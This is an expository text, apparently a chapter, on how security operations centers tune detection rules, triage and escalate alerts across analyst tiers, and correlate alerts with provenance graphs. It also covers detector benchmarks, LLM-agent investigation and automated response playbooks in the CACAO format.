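Suppose the manufacturer's engineer wants to get rid of the ten daily alerts from the sales template. The engineer could ask the sales department to stop using it, but probably has no authority to insist. Deleting the rule would lose the detection altogether, and lowering its level would leave just as many alerts. Rewriting it more precisely is slow and may be impossible if the records don't distinguish the template from an attack. (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues (2025), in *Ruling the Unruly*, address the design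 of network rules that are less noisy to begin with.) The easiest solution is an exclusion, which replaces the rule's condition line with these three:

```yaml
    filter:
        CommandLine|contains: 'quote_template.ps1'
    condition: selection and not filter
```

The sales alerts stop. But an intruder who names a script quote_template.ps1 will now raise no alert either.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, measured what happens to such exclusions in the main public collection of Sigma rules. Over nine years, engineers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 87% were still in force after three years. Whether the rule was the only one in the collection for its ATT&CK technique made no measurable difference, although an exclusion in such a rule leaves no other rule to catch the attack. Many exclusions were also easy to exploit. Of those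 that named a file or folder, 64% would cover any program that an ordinary user gave the right name. Another 33% were safer, because an intruder would first need permission to write to a protected folder.

Exclusions probably last so long because engineers review a rule when it produces too many alerts, and an exclusion removes the alerts that would prompt another review. Nobody is assigned to check whether the sales department still uses its template.

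This evidence comes from a public collection, and a SOC may maintain its own rules better. The researchers used software to identify exclusions, and one person checked a sample by hand and confirmed about 83% of it. But many organizations copy rules from this collection along with their exclusions, including those for software the organizations have never used.

SOCs also reduce the number of alerts by merging them. NCSA's monitoring tool combined many scans by one attacker into a single alert that didn't list the machines scanned. As a result, Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only 52% of the alerts. They recovered many of the missing targets from connection records, which NCSA deletes after two years.

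Engineers quickly notice when a rule produces too many alerts, but they may never find out that it has missed an attack. Vermeer and colleagues interviewed 17 people, all of whom judged a rule by how many alerts it produced. Sixteen mentioned false positives, but only three mentioned missed attacks. At NCSA, four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 raised no relevant network alert, and the SOC learned of them from users or other people and tools. In one of the four, an intruder used a stolen account to mine cryptocurrency on the center's computers. The SOC then wrote a rule for mining, which later caught someone mining from an internal account.

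## How analysts add context to alerts and pass them up the tiers

Because enrichment is a chain of lookups, one wrong answer early on can spoil everything after it.

Suppose that at 14:05 on a Wednesday, the manufacturer's network sensor raises an alert because an internal machine has contacted an address on a list of hostile servers. The analyst has four things to find out:

1. What is the outside address? A reputation service reports that malware used it two years ago, but a hosting company now runs hundreds of ordinary websites there.
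2. Which machine contacted it? The alert gives only a network address. The log of address loans shows that a sales laptop held it at 14:05 and that a visitor's phone took it over at 14:20.
3. Who was using the machine? Login records name a sales manager.
4. Is this normal? The laptop has contacted the same outside address every Wednesday for months, just before a weekly video call, and so have other laptops in sales.

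The last answer probably settles the case, but only if the second answer was right. An analyst who looks up who has the address now, instead of who had it at 14:05, will investigate the visitor's phone, find no earlier contact with the outside address, and have a good reason to escalate. The later lookups will all work properly, and none will reveal the mistake.

Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *‘Give Me Structure’*, worked with a commercial SOC in Eindhoven to try to document the full process of investigating network alerts. An experienced analyst recorded what information was needed to investigate ten alerts, and two more senior experts tested the resulting process until all three agreed. The process has 13 steps in four stages. The analyst first checks whether the alert is relevant (how specific and how old the rule is, and whether the customer's contract covers that network),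 then looks for other alerts, examines the machine and its traffic, and looks for evidence of an attack and of its success. The process lists what to look at but sets no thresholds for the decision.

Software can do part of this. Kersten, Darré and colleagues (2025), in *A Security Alert Investigation Tool Supporting Tier 1 Analysts*, built the process into the SOC's SIEM. They automated a lookup only if its query kept the same form from case to case, so the tool fills in the age of the rule and prepares a search for earlier alerts of the same kind. Some of its prepared searches cover the 30 minutes before and after the alert. In a trial, one analyst wrongly dismissed an attack because nothing relevant happened in the half hour afterwards. The analyst had widened the search for other alerts, but here looked only at the evidence within the default window.

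### What each tier decides

SOCs divide their tiers in different ways, and some buy the first one from an outside company. At the manufacturer, the division might look like this:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on | One alert | One suspected incident | The intruder, across incidents |
| Decides | Whether to close or escalate | Whether there is an incident, and how far it has spread | How the intruder works, and what else they may have reached |
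| May do | Look things up, phone a user, close the ticket | Search all logs, declare an incident | Take machines apart for evidence, request new logging, advise on containment |
| Hands over | The alert and the evidence for escalating it | A timeline, with the affected machines and accounts | An account of the intruder, and changes to the defenses |

In the false invoice incident, the tier 1 analyst had to judge one laptop, and the tier 2 analyst had to trace the intruder as far as the warehouse server. A tier 3 analyst would want to know whether the same intruder had been in the company before, who else had received the invoice, and what the intruder was likely to try next.

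By the four tests, tier 1 is the most bounded of these roles. The queue sets the task, the analyst can do little except close or escalate, and the aim ends with the ticket. But tier 1 analysts have a lot of freedom in choosing evidence, and they use it differently. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues had five of them think aloud during 400 investigations at a commercial SOC. Some went through the evidence in a steady order, while one switched between the logs and a reputation service eight times on a single alert. In 22% of investigations, the analysts remembered something about other alerts instead of looking it up, and they sometimes recognized a hostile address from an earlier case. The job description doesn't require them to carry knowledge from one ticket to the next, and a software component built to the same description might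 not do it.

Tier 2 work is less bounded. A ticket starts it, but the analyst decides what to investigate, can follow the evidence into any log, and pursues the same goal until the incident is over. A tier 3 analyst sets most of the questions and can ask for evidence that nobody was collecting. The tier 3 goal has no natural end, because the intruder may come back.

At higher tiers, an analyst's task broadens much more than the range of actions they are allowed to take. Even the tier 3 analyst cannot disconnect the warehouse server without approval from the head of operations. The company can't specify in advance what its upper-tier analysts should look for, so it controls them mainly by limiting what they may do.

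### When the queue forces shallow decisions

The time available for each alert is 60 minutes times the number of analysts on shift, divided by the alerts per hour. In the trial of the Eindhoven tool, four tier 1 analysts took a median of ten minutes per alert, with a range from 3 to 44. If the manufacturer has two analysts on shift and alerts arrive evenly, this gives:

| Alerts per hour | Minutes available per alert | Alerts left after eight hours, at ten minutes each |
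|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 0 |
| 12 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 8 | 24 |
| 24 | 5 | 96 |
| 40 | 3 | 224 |

Real alerts come in bursts, and analysts cannot save up their quiet minutes, so a queue would often form even at 12 an hour.

Assuming two analysts on every shift is also generous. The *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), from a security training institute, found that 79% of SOCs run around the clock and that the most commonly reported staff size is ten. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one analyst on shift at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours each, or about five after allowing for holidays and sickness. A staff of ten could therefore keep two analysts on shift only if all ten had no other duties.

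Once the queue is too long, analysts must either leave alerts waiting or spend less time on each. Spending less time does the most harm to the investigation of real attacks, which takes longer. In the tool trial, the median investigation took 7 minutes for alerts that analysts should close and 16.5 minutes for alerts from attacks. At 24 alerts an hour, the analyst has most of the time that a typical harmless alert needs, but less than a third of what an attack needs. The analyst can't set aside more time for the attacks, because they have to investigate the alerts to find out which ones come from attacks.

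Ten minutes is a rough figure because these analysts had to think aloud, which probably slowed them down, and because a few very long investigations would push the average above the median. Still, it shows how much SOCs differ in workload. The research center NCSA had almost 14,000 alerts a day left after automatic blocking. At ten minutes each, it would need about 97 analysts on every shift, so it cannot examine them one at a time. An organization with the reported median of 100 alerts a day would need less than one analyst per shift.

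### How well tier 1 analysts judge alerts

To test the 13-step process, Kersten and colleagues had ten newly recruited tier 1 analysts, all student interns, judge 80 alerts each from a pool of 200. Of these, 178 came from a real customer's network, and 22 came from attacks that the researchers had planted by replaying recorded malware traffic. Five analysts followed the process and five worked as usual. The researchers scored the answers on 50 alerts that a tier 2 analyst had also judged, including all 22 from attacks:

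| | Attack alerts correctly escalated | Other alerts correctly closed |
|---|---|---|
| With the process | 39 of 44 (89%) | 53 of 56 (95%) |
| Without it | 29 of 44 (66%) | 53 of 56 (95%) |

The process helped only with attacks, where mistakes matter most. But the groups were small, and the researchers did not assign people to them at random. The first five recruits got the process and some extra training, and the next five got neither.

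Analysts without the process often closed an alert on a single clue. One dismissed a connection to a botnet's control server because it involved only ten packets, and the analyst took anything "below 50" to be harmless. The SOC had no such limit for this kind of alert, and the researchers later learned that the number came from a rule of thumb about password guessing. Two others dismissed an attack because alerts based on JA3, a fingerprint of how a program sets up encrypted connections, had always been false alarms. An analyst who followed the process had the same expectation ("JA3 is never interesting for us") but collected more evidence and escalated the alert.

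Such shortcuts were common in the think-aloud study. The analysts looked at the machine and its traffic in 97% of investigations, but considered the alert's relevance in only 53% and other alerts in 48%. Only one of the five analysts ever looked up how often an alert had occurred before. In 24 investigations, a direct reason they gave for closing the alert was a "404" response, which means that the requested web page did not exist.

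Skipping further checks is often sensible. If the page didn't exist, the machine cannot have downloaded malware from it, and more checks would waste time. When four other analysts repeated 18 of the investigations with the support tool, two analysts per alert, they checked relevance every time and other alerts in 89% of cases. They also needed fewer steps for attacks (a median of 5.5 instead of 8). But Kersten and colleagues observed that the simplest alerts may take longer with the tool, because analysts keep looking after they have enough evidence to close the alert.

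Having the evidence doesn't guarantee the right decision either. Kersten and colleagues also tested the tool on 57 cybersecurity students, who were each asked to judge three alerts, and 54 completed the exercise properly. The students with the tool did better on the two harmless alerts but worse on the real attack, which 67% of them recognized, compared with 83% of those without it. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the researchers estimated that they would have needed about 180 students to detect the largest one reliably. Five of the eight tool users who misjudged the attack had noticed a key piece of evidence, that the attacker connected successfully. They may not have understood what the SOC wanted them to escalate.

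### Right answers without reasons

A tier 2 analyst who receives an alert needs to know why tier 1 escalated it. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested whether analysts can explain such decisions. They gave 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC six real cases from its own SIEM and 30 minutes to decide whether each was a true or false alarm and to explain why.

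The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions, or 83%. Four of the six cases were false alarms, so someone who called every case a false alarm would have scored 67%. The analysts gave reasons for 57 of their correct decisions, but the researchers accepted only 22 of those explanations, or 39%. In one case, a firewall rule for software developers had caused the alerts. Eleven analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one could explain it, and some said it just felt normal. By contrast, eight of the 12 could explain a scheduled security scan, because the SOC's list of machines identified the scanner.

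Many analysts complained that information was missing, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the list of machines. They apparently could not find and combine it in about five minutes per case. Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations. The researchers set a high standard and did not let analysts consult each other, so some may have known more than they wrote. But a colleague who receives only the alert's name, "suspected botnet", will have to gather the context again.

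In earlier fieldwork cited by Kersten and colleagues, Sundaramurthy and colleagues studied SOCs from the inside as anthropologists. They also found that analysts often decided by intuition and could not explain their reasoning, and concluded that understanding the work is "nearly impossible without doing the job". Writing everything into a playbook has a drawback too. In some managed SOCs, tier 1 analysts do little more than follow a fixed procedure for each type of alert, which seems to make burnout more likely. Analysts who burn out and leave take with them any local knowledge that nobody wrote down.

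### Why a wrong closure is worse than a wrong escalation

If tier 1 escalates a harmless alert, a senior analyst spends a few minutes checking and closing it. But nobody looks again at a real alert that tier 1 has closed unless something else draws attention to the intrusion.

How sure an analyst should be before closing an alert depends on the cost of a senior analyst's time, E, and the cost of missing an intrusion, M. If p is the probability that the alert is a real intrusion, escalating costs E and closing costs p × M on average, so the analyst should escalate whenever p is greater than E/M. Suppose a senior review takes 20 minutes and costs $30, and a missed intrusion costs $300,000. The threshold is then 1 in 10,000. An analyst who is 99.9% sure that an alert is harmless should still escalate it, because the remaining 1 in 1,000 chance of an intrusion is above the threshold.

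No SOC could follow this rule for long. At 15 alerts an hour, escalating everything would keep five senior analysts fully occupied on every shift. Once they are busy, each additional escalation delays the others, one of which may be a real incident. Tier 1 has to close most alerts to keep these delays short.

Even so, tier 1 analysts seem to close too many attack alerts, which is a more harmful mistake than escalating an alert unnecessarily. Across both groups in the 2023 experiment, they wrongly closed 20 of 88 attack alerts (23%) and wrongly escalated 6 of 112 other alerts (5%). At least one of those six escalations was reasonable, because the analyst could not see how the machine had behaved and wanted tier 2 to check.

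An intrusion often raises several alerts, which gives the SOC more chances to catch it. But misses are not independent, because an analyst who believes that JA3 alerts are never interesting will close every JA3 alert the intrusion raises, and so will a colleague who has learned the same thing. If misses were independent, analysts who missed 23% of alerts would miss all three alerts from an intrusion only about 1% of the time.

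Analysts also get lopsided feedback, because a senior analyst sees every wrong escalation and can complain about it, while a wrong closure may never be discovered. The usual statistics don't help, since the most widely reported one has for ten years been the number of incidents handled (Crowley, 2026, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*). Rechecking a random sample of closed tickets would help a little, but if one in 10,000 involves a missed intrusion, a sample of 100 has only a 1% chance of including it. Planting attacks, as the researchers did, is a better way to measure how many attacks tier 1 misses.

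### Whether to keep the tiers

The strongest reason to abolish tiers is that they give the least experienced people the decision nobody checks. Tiers also require a handover, where the analyst's reasoning gets lost. Without them, whoever opens an alert could follow it to the end and learn how both closed and escalated cases turned out. The work would also be more varied. In Crowley's survey, 26% of respondents chose meaningful work as the most effective way to keep SOC staff, 24% chose career progression and 14% chose money. As AI systems take over tier 1 work, a separate human tier for it becomes harder to justify.

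On the other hand, skilled analysts are scarce, and respondents to the same survey named this shortage as their biggest challenge. Tier 1 saves skilled analysts time, and within months of starting, the Eindhoven interns correctly closed 95% of the alerts that needed no action. A SOC that hires only experienced people relies on someone else to train them. Tiers also let an employer give newcomers fewer permissions and offer analysts the career progression they want.

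The survey did not compare SOCs with and without tiers, so it cannot show whether tiers work better. The answer probably depends more on the number of alerts than on any general principle. A SOC that gets four alerts an hour can show each one to an experienced analyst, but one that gets 40 needs a first tier or software that removes most of them. Whatever the number of alerts, a team of ten will struggle to staff three tiers around the clock.

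Analysts at the SOC in the think-aloud study handled alerts one at a time, and abolishing tiers would not by itself change that. They had instructions to escalate each alert separately, even when several belonged to the same attack. Each batch in the study contained every alert from one planted attack, so in 24 of the 44 investigations of attack alerts, the analyst had already examined another alert from the same attack. An analyst mentioned this in only one of those 24 investigations.

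## How separate alerts are joined into one account of an attack

The simplest way to join alerts is to group those that share a machine, an account or a period of time, and most SIEMs can do this. In the false invoice incident, grouping by account would have connected the PowerShell alert at 9:41 with any alert about the login to the warehouse server at 10:05, because both involved the clerk's account.

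It is hard to decide how far back to look. Suppose the manufacturer gets 15 alerts an hour, nearly all harmless. A one-hour window contains only about 15 alerts, but an intruder who steals a password in March may not use it until April. A 30-day window contains 10,800. Grouping those by machine as well leaves an average of five or six alerts for each of 2,000 machines, though a busy server would have many more. But if the intruder moves to another machine, the alerts from the same attack end up in separate groups. In *HOLMES*, Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues (2018) made a similar criticism of SIEMs, writing that timestamps are useful but often too imprecise to connect the steps of an attack that crosses many machines over weeks or months.

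An analyst really wants to know whether one event led to another, which a shared hour or username can only hint at.

### A provenance graph drawn by hand

A provenance graph shows which processes, files and network connections caused or influenced which others. Each process, file or connection is a node, and each recorded event is an arrow between two nodes, pointing in the direction that information or control flowed. When a program reads a file, the arrow goes from the file to the program, and when it writes one, the arrow goes the other way.

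Suppose the intruder at the manufacturer managed to copy the customer list before the company disconnected the server. The arrows would be:

| Time | From | To | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:39 | Mail server | Outlook | Outlook received the message |
| 9:40 | Outlook | invoice.docx | Outlook saved the attachment |
| 9:40 | invoice.docx | Word | Word opened it |
| 9:40 | Word | PowerShell | Word started PowerShell |
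| 9:41 | Hostile web address | PowerShell | PowerShell downloaded a program |
| 9:41 | PowerShell | helper.exe | PowerShell started the program |
| 9:52 | Password memory | helper.exe | The program read the clerk's password |
| 10:05 | helper.exe | Remote session | The program logged in to the warehouse server |
| 10:20 | customers.xlsx | Remote session | The session read the customer list |
| 10:24 | Remote session | stock.zip | The session wrote the list to an archive |
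| 10:31 | Remote session | Outside address | The session sent the data out |
| 10:40 | stock.zip | Search indexer | The server's search software read the archive |

Suppose also that the first alert is about the transfer at 10:31. Backward tracing starts there and collects every earlier arrow into the remote session, then every still earlier arrow into the nodes those arrows came from, and so on. The trace leads back through helper.exe, PowerShell and Word to the invoice, which is how the intruder got in. King and Chen built a well-known early tool for this, BackTracker, in 2003.

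Forward tracing follows the arrows out of a node, always to later events. Tracing forward from the invoice reaches the server, the archive and the outside address, which shows how far the intruder got. It doesn't reach the customer list, because the intruder read that file without changing it. Tracing backward from the outside address does reach the list, so an investigator needs both directions.

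Unlike a list of ATT&CK techniques, the graph can also show whether the login at 10:05 came from this intruder or from someone else who had bought the clerk's password. Here the arrow starts at helper.exe, so the login was part of the same intrusion. Software can draw that arrow by matching the laptop's record of an outgoing connection with the server's record of an incoming one. But if the intruder had copied the password to their own computer and logged in from there, the graph would split into two unconnected pieces, because the company cannot monitor that computer.

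### Dependency explosion

Forward tracing also reached the search indexer, which had nothing to do with the attack. Backward tracing has a worse problem with Outlook. If the clerk opened Outlook at 8:00 and it had received 60 messages by 9:40, the operating system's log shows 60 messages going in and one attachment coming out, but not which message the attachment came from, so the trace has to include all 60.

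Researchers call this dependency explosion, and any long-running program can cause it. *NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated attack in which an employee downloaded malware with Internet Explorer, and a technician later used the same browser process to download a diagnostic tool. An analyst could not tell from the graph which connection had delivered which file. The company's detector raised over 100 alerts on the day of the attack, and their graphs averaged about 2,000 nodes each.

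One remedy is to split a program's activity into units, such as one per email. But this often means modifying the program's source code, which a company usually can't do with software it has bought. The systems researchers built between 2018 and 2020 mostly left programs unmodified and tried to pick out the important paths instead.

### Matching stages

HOLMES looks for paths that resemble a kill chain. Each of its rules describes an attack technique and assigns it a severity and one of seven stages, from initial compromise to covering tracks. Many rules have prerequisites. For instance, a program that starts a command shell counts as establishing a foothold only if a sufficiently strong path leads back to a suspected compromise.

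HOLMES measures the strength of a path by the smallest number of separate process families an attacker would have to compromise to control the whole path. If the remote session starts another program, the number is one, because that program descends from the session. Between the remote session and the search indexer, the number is two, because Windows started the indexer independently and the intruder would need a second exploit to take it over. HOLMES ignores paths whose number is above a set limit.

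It then scores each connected group of matches. S₁ to S₇ are the highest severities found in the seven stages (2 for low, 6 for medium, 8 for high, 10 for critical, and 1 if nothing matched), and the weights w let an organization emphasize some stages:

score = S₁^w₁ × S₂^w₂ × … × S₇^w₇

HOLMES multiplies weighted severity scores together and raises an alarm if the product reaches a threshold. A chain of moderate signs therefore counts for far more than one alarming event. Milajerdi and colleagues' main example is an attack on a web server with severities of medium, low, high, high, none, high and medium. With every weight set to 1, its score is 6 × 2 × 8 × 8 × 1 × 8 × 6 = 36,864, while a single critical match scores 10. In one test, HOLMES reduced about three million events from five days to 86 suspicious steps.

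HOLMES inherits the kill chain's weakness against insiders. Its rule for detecting the theft of sensitive data requires paths from both an initial compromise and internal reconnaissance, so it can miss a dishonest employee whose activity produces neither.

### Scoring rarity

NoDoze scores alerts without needing a list of stages. It takes an alert from an existing detector, traces backward and forward from it, and looks up how often each event on the paths has happened in the organization before. It gives rare events high scores, then combines the scores along neighboring arrows into one score for the alert.

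A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Suppose that when Word starts another program, it is PowerShell one time in 100. After the sales template does this, PowerShell nearly always opens the same price file, so the whole chain has a probability of about 1 in 100. After the false invoice, PowerShell starts an unknown program (1 in 500), which logs in to a server (1 in 200), and the chain's probability is 1 in 10 million. The detection rule sees two identical alerts, but the chains are very different. (A real system must also correct for length, because a long chain of ordinary events has a low probability too.)

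Hassan and colleagues tested NoDoze on 364 alerts at NEC Labs America, 50 of them from simulated attacks, and estimated that it would remove 84% of the false alarms. That would leave about 50 false alarms and 50 real ones, a much better ratio than a SOC could expect, because few organizations face 50 attacks in five days. NoDoze also consistently ranked the real alerts above the false ones, which is more informative than the ratio. Like other anomaly detectors, though, it relies on rarity, which is an imperfect guide to whether an alert is real.

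*Tactical Provenance Analysis for Endpoint Detection and Response Systems* (Hassan, Bates and Marino, 2020) describes RapSheet, which makes the graph smaller by using alerts from an EDR product as its nodes. An arrow from one alert to another means that the events behind the first led to the events behind the second. This suits companies that cannot afford to keep full logs for long, but the graph cannot include attack steps that raised no alert.

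### Learned detectors and their near-perfect scores

Most later systems learned what normal graphs look like. *Kairos* (2023) used a graph neural network, which computes a description of each node from its neighbors, to score how abnormal each event was. Papers on many such systems reported almost perfect detection.

Most of these results come from data released by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In its Transparent Computing program, hired attackers broke into monitored computers while software recorded what every process did. Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, rebuilt eight leading systems in one framework and concluded that none was ready for practical use. A simple neural network matched or beat the best of them on five of seven DARPA datasets.

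The network, Velox, takes the names of the two things involved in an event, such as a command and a file path, and predicts the kind of event. It treats the event as suspicious if the prediction is bad. In *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bilot and Pasquier (2025) wrote that they had not expected names alone to reveal attacks so well.

They also found that earlier researchers had marked far too many nodes as malicious, often by including everything within two steps of a known malicious node. They checked the data by hand and found that only 41 to 123 nodes per dataset belonged to the attacks, whereas earlier work had marked thousands.

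Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, traced what this did to one result. ThreaTrace, a detector from this period, raised 994 alarms on the Cadets dataset, and an analyst checking them would have found only seven on nodes that ThreaTrace's own list marked as malicious. But its scoring method counted a malicious node as detected if there was an alarm within two steps of it. This gave 12,847 detections and 843 false alarms, so its precision (the share of detections that are correct) was 12,847 out of 13,690, or 94%.

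Moon and colleagues also found that four of the nine programs they inspected, including Velox, used the answers to the test to choose a version of the model or a threshold. They measured the effect on Velox and on Orthrus, a more complex system from the same research group, using a score that is 1 when a detector finds every attack without false alarms. Choosing without the answers lowered average scores by 0.16 to 0.33, and Velox fell from 0.76 to 0.42 on the Theia dataset. The two systems' ranking did not change on either dataset tested.

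A programming error gave Velox some information about how many events pointed to each node, so it was not working from names alone. With the error fixed, Velox did worse on Cadets, while the effect on Theia was unclear. Simple models can still compete with complex ones, but the comparison no longer shows that a detector can do without the graph.

### What the DARPA data can show

Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, tested a method even simpler than Velox. They listed the names and paths of all programs seen in training and flagged any process not on the list. At the thresholds set in advance, this method had a higher F1 score than every learned system on all four DARPA datasets they used. F1 combines precision with the share of malicious processes found.

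The winner's scores were very low, between 0.006 and 0.27 out of 1. Most of the learned systems flagged almost nothing. On Cadets, 88% of what Velox flagged was malicious, but its F1 was 0.007 because it missed nearly all of the attack's other processes. That may be enough for an alert, since an analyst needs only one real lead to start, but it is far from a full account of the attack.

The data limit how well any model can perform. Cadets contains only 130 different commands across nearly 225,000 processes, and another dataset, FiveDirections, records a command for 3.1% of its processes. On Theia, which has the most complete records, the researchers' graph-based model ranked malicious processes much better than the other learned systems. With a lower threshold, it reached an F1 of 0.62, against 0.27 for the list, although they chose that threshold after trying several on the test data.

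DARPA's datasets are therefore good for checking whether a method can find and connect the steps of a known attack, and for comparing methods under the same rules. They are poor evidence of how many false alarms a company would get, because much of the ordinary activity is artificial. They also make some attacks easy to catch, because an attacker's program with a new name stands out on a machine where nobody installs anything.

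### Real customers and running costs

*How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five learned systems on data from customers of two commercial security services. The data included two real attacks. One secretly mined cryptocurrency on more than 2,000 cloud servers. The other began stealing information before anyone installed monitoring, so the detectors' examples of normal behavior included the attack.

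The researchers measured how often a detector scores a malicious node above a harmless one, where guessing gives 50%. The five systems averaged 61% on the mining attack and 57% on the information theft. NodLink did much better, scoring over 92% on both, largely because it looks at the text of commands, but it still produced 39,830 false positives on a single server. It also flagged about 27,000 malicious nodes, of which only 112 were distinct. The same few programs had run over and over, so an analyst could spend days rediscovering one attack.

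Three of the five systems also flagged more than 23% of harmless activity on a computer whose user did new things every day. In one of the DARPA collections, less than 20% of the records were new for over 96% of processes, but on a real machine this was true of only about 65%. Grouping similar processes and treating the common ones as harmless cut NodLink's false positive rate from about 25% to 10%, but it might also hide an intruder who repeats the same action often enough.

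Computing time seems a smaller obstacle, at least for some designs. Oliver, Batta and colleagues (2024) noted in *Carbon Filter* that provenance methods can take over a minute per alert. At a minute each, the alerts that remain each day after automatic blocking at NCSA, a research center, would keep about ten computers busy, which would cost far less than paying analysts to examine them. A security vendor with thousands of customers would find it harder. The fastest system that Xiao and colleagues tested scored a graph of over 600,000 elements in about four seconds, not counting the time to build it.

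### Agents that follow the graph

All these systems process the evidence in a fixed way. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that the systems don't decide what else to look up when the evidence is unclear. This makes them tightly bounded under the second of the four tests.

Yan, An and colleagues (2026), in *ProvAgent*, loosened this limit by adding four AI agents to a learned detector. The detector looks for programs that behave unlike others of the same name, such as a web server that searches through files. The agents then investigate its alerts:

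1. The Analyst compares each suspicious node with harmless ones that have the same name or behave similarly, and confirms or rejects it.
2. The Investigator examines what surrounds each confirmed node in the graph and sends new leads back to the Analyst.
3. The Leader arranges the confirmed events into a kill chain and looks for gaps. If an intruder has spread to another machine but nobody has found a stolen password, it asks the others to look for one.
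4. The Reporter writes up the result.

Yan and colleagues tested this on five DARPA attacks with 49 known traces, such as files and addresses. The detector alone found 14. The investigation raised the total to 33 with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 and 40 with GPT-5.2, a large gain in completeness, which the learned detectors lacked. But DARPA's reports on these attacks had been public for years and may have been in the language models' training data. Runs cost between $0.06 and about $3 per day of logs.

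When the researchers removed both kinds of comparison from the Analyst, dependency explosion returned, this time caused by the agents' judgments. The Analyst kept confirming harmless oddities as attacks, the Investigator kept finding more, and the investigation grew until it ran out of computing resources.

### Cause and purpose

A provenance graph is best at showing what caused what. Some arrows are certain, such as the one from Word to PowerShell, because the operating system records which program started which. Arrows through files and long-running programs show only possible influences, and most of the methods above try to estimate which of these matter.

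The graph doesn't record why the intruder wanted the customer list. Milajerdi and colleagues call the stages of an attack a "high-level abstraction of the attacker's intentions", and HOLMES labels the theft of sensitive data as completing the mission. But the people who wrote the template chose that label before the attack began. It would be the same whether the intruder planned to sell the list to a competitor, demand money for not publishing it, or send false invoices to everyone on it. In the last case the company would want to warn its customers at once, but it couldn't tell from the graph that it needed to.

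ProvAgent's Leader reasons more freely about what an intruder might do next, but it too works from set stages. If it cannot fit the remaining events into a chain, it treats them as false positives. It also assumes that all of a day's alerts belong to one attack. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that it could therefore merge two intruders active on the same day into one false account, or split one intruder's week-long attack into several unrelated ones.

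## How response playbooks work and where they break

In the false invoice incident, the manufacturer's playbook could isolate a laptop within a minute, but only on the commander's order. The intruder reached the warehouse server at 10:05, 25 minutes after the clerk opened the attachment. If the after-action review concludes that the playbook should have isolated the laptop without waiting for anyone, the company has to write down exactly when software may isolate a laptop on its own.

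### A playbook for malware on a laptop

The trigger is an EDR alert that Word has started a scripting tool, or that a program matches known malware. The SOAR software then works through these steps:

1. Look up the machine in the company's inventory. If it isn't an employee's laptop, call the analyst on duty and stop.
2. Compare the script with the approved sales template. If the contents are identical, close the ticket as a benign trigger.
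3. Check the outside address with a reputation service, and search the SIEM for other machines that have contacted it.
4. If the service lists the address as hostile, or if the address is less than 30 days old and no other machine has contacted it, go straight to step 6.
5. Otherwise, ask the analyst whether to isolate the laptop. If the analyst says no, close the ticket. If there is no answer within 15 minutes, call a senior analyst.
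6. Isolate the laptop through the EDR software, which blocks every connection except its own. Check a minute later that the laptop is really cut off, and call the analyst if it isn't.
7. If the user has an ordinary account, end its open sessions and reset the password. If the account has administrator rights, ask the incident commander first.
8. Search for the same file on other machines, and for anything the account has logged in to since the alert. If either search finds something, call a senior analyst.
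9. Show the analyst the evidence and ask whether technicians should wipe the laptop or release it.
10. When the laptop is clean, give the employee the new password by phone, record every action and close the ticket.

Step 2 compares the script's contents because an intruder can easily copy its name. Step 6 comes before step 7 because the clerk might otherwise type the new password into a laptop that the intruder still controls.

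*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) argues that an automated workflow must separate classifying an alert, approving a response and carrying it out. Here, steps 1 to 4 classify the alert and step 6 carries out a response. Approval comes either from the analyst in step 5 or from the managers who, months earlier, agreed to the conditions in step 4.

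On the day of the false invoice, the web address would have met the second condition in step 4, and this playbook would have isolated the laptop at about 9:43.

### The same steps in a shared format

Each SOAR product has its own way of storing playbooks. CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations) is an open format meant to let organizations exchange them, which the standards body OASIS defines in OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0* (2023). With the identifiers shortened, and only the first condition of step 4 included, steps 4 to 6 could look like this:

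```json
"if-condition--4": {
  "type": "if-condition",
  "condition": "__address_verdict__:value == 'hostile'",
  "on_true": "action--6",
  "on_false": "action--5"
},
"action--5": {
  "type": "action",
  "commands": [
    { "type": "manual", "command": "Decide whether to isolate this laptop" }
  ],
  "agent": "individual--duty-analyst",
  "timeout": 900000,
  "on_success": "if-condition--5-answer",
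  "on_failure": "action--5-call-senior"
},
"action--6": {
  "type": "action",
  "commands": [
    { "type": "http-api", "command": "/v1/isolate?id=__device_id__:value" }
  ],
  "agent": "http-api--edr",
  "timeout": 60000,
  "on_success": "action--7",
  "on_failure": "action--6-call-analyst"
}
```

In CACAO, an "agent" is whatever carries out a command, so the analyst and the EDR system are both agents. A step for a person has the command type "manual". A step that exceeds its timeout, which is set in milliseconds, counts as failed. The playbook then continues with the step named under "on_failure" or, if the author named none, with a general exception handler. Other step types repeat an action, run several at once, or start another playbook.

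Organizations can share playbooks in the CACAO format, but OASIS, which publishes the standard, expects most playbooks to need changes before another organization can use them, because tools and permissions differ. Software may also support only part of the standard. According to COSSAS's *Executable playbooks*, version 1.0 of SOARCA, an open-source program that runs CACAO playbooks, handled only start, end, action and if/else steps.

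### Why a playbook is so clearly bounded

SOAR software adds what a written playbook lacks: connections and credentials for the EDR, the SIEM and the account system, and the means to pass results from one step to the next, send questions to people and keep a record. *Reviewing BPMN as a Modeling Notation for CACAO Security Playbooks* (2023) describes SOAR's purpose as coordinating software and people according to the playbook.

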